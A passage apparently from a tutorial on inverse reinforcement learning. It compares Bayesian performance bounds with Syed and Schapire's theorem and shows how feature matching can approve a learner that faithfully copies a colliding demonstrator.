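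Brown and Niekum looked for evidence that doesn't take thousands of demonstrations. They sample rewards in proportion to how well each explains the expert's actions, calculate how much the learner would lose under each one, and report a high percentile of the losses. They tested this on 200 grids of 9 by 9 cells, with eight features and γ = 0.9, using policies learned by the projection method.

| Demonstrations | Bound from sampled rewards | Bound from Syed and Schapire's theorem |
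|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

No policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, so the theorem's bounds are useless at all three sizes. (Brown and Niekum's printed formula gives about 102 for one demonstration instead of 142.59, but that is still far above 10.) The bounds from sampled rewards were at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the same idea into a rule for when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. A set of demonstrations D is sufficient when

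P( regret ≤ ε | D ) ≥ α

where regret is the loss under the demonstrator's true reward and α is the required confidence.

A Bayesian "95% guarantee" means something different from one based on Hoeffding's inequality. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, the 5% is the chance that the recordings of the expert are unrepresentative; otherwise, the bound holds whichever allowed reward is the true one. The Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the possible rewards, so their 95% depends on the designer's initial beliefs and on a model of how reliably the expert picks good actions. An auditor should ask which kind of guarantee is being claimed and, if it is Bayesian, whether it still holds when the assumed reliability changes.

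### A faithful copy of a bad driver

The nasty style shows why an auditor has to ask the third question before measuring the match. The demonstrator was in a collision for 140 of the 1,200 samples, or 14 seconds out of two minutes. The learner's collision rate is equivalent to 16 seconds over the same period. Suppose the user's reward is −1 for each step in a collision and zero otherwise. The demonstrator then earns −0.117 per step and the learner −0.133. The learner performs well by this measure because it is within 0.017 of its expert, but a car that never hit anything would earn 0.

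The matching test can even pass a worse driver and fail a better one. With a tolerance of 0.15 per feature, the nasty learner matches the nasty demonstration on all six published features. The nice learner would fail the same test because it spends 23% of its time in the middle lane, while the nasty demonstrator spends 47%.

Before anyone trains a learner on the recording, the auditor can find the problem by checking the demonstrator's own totals. Fourteen seconds of contact in two minutes is reason enough to reject the recording.
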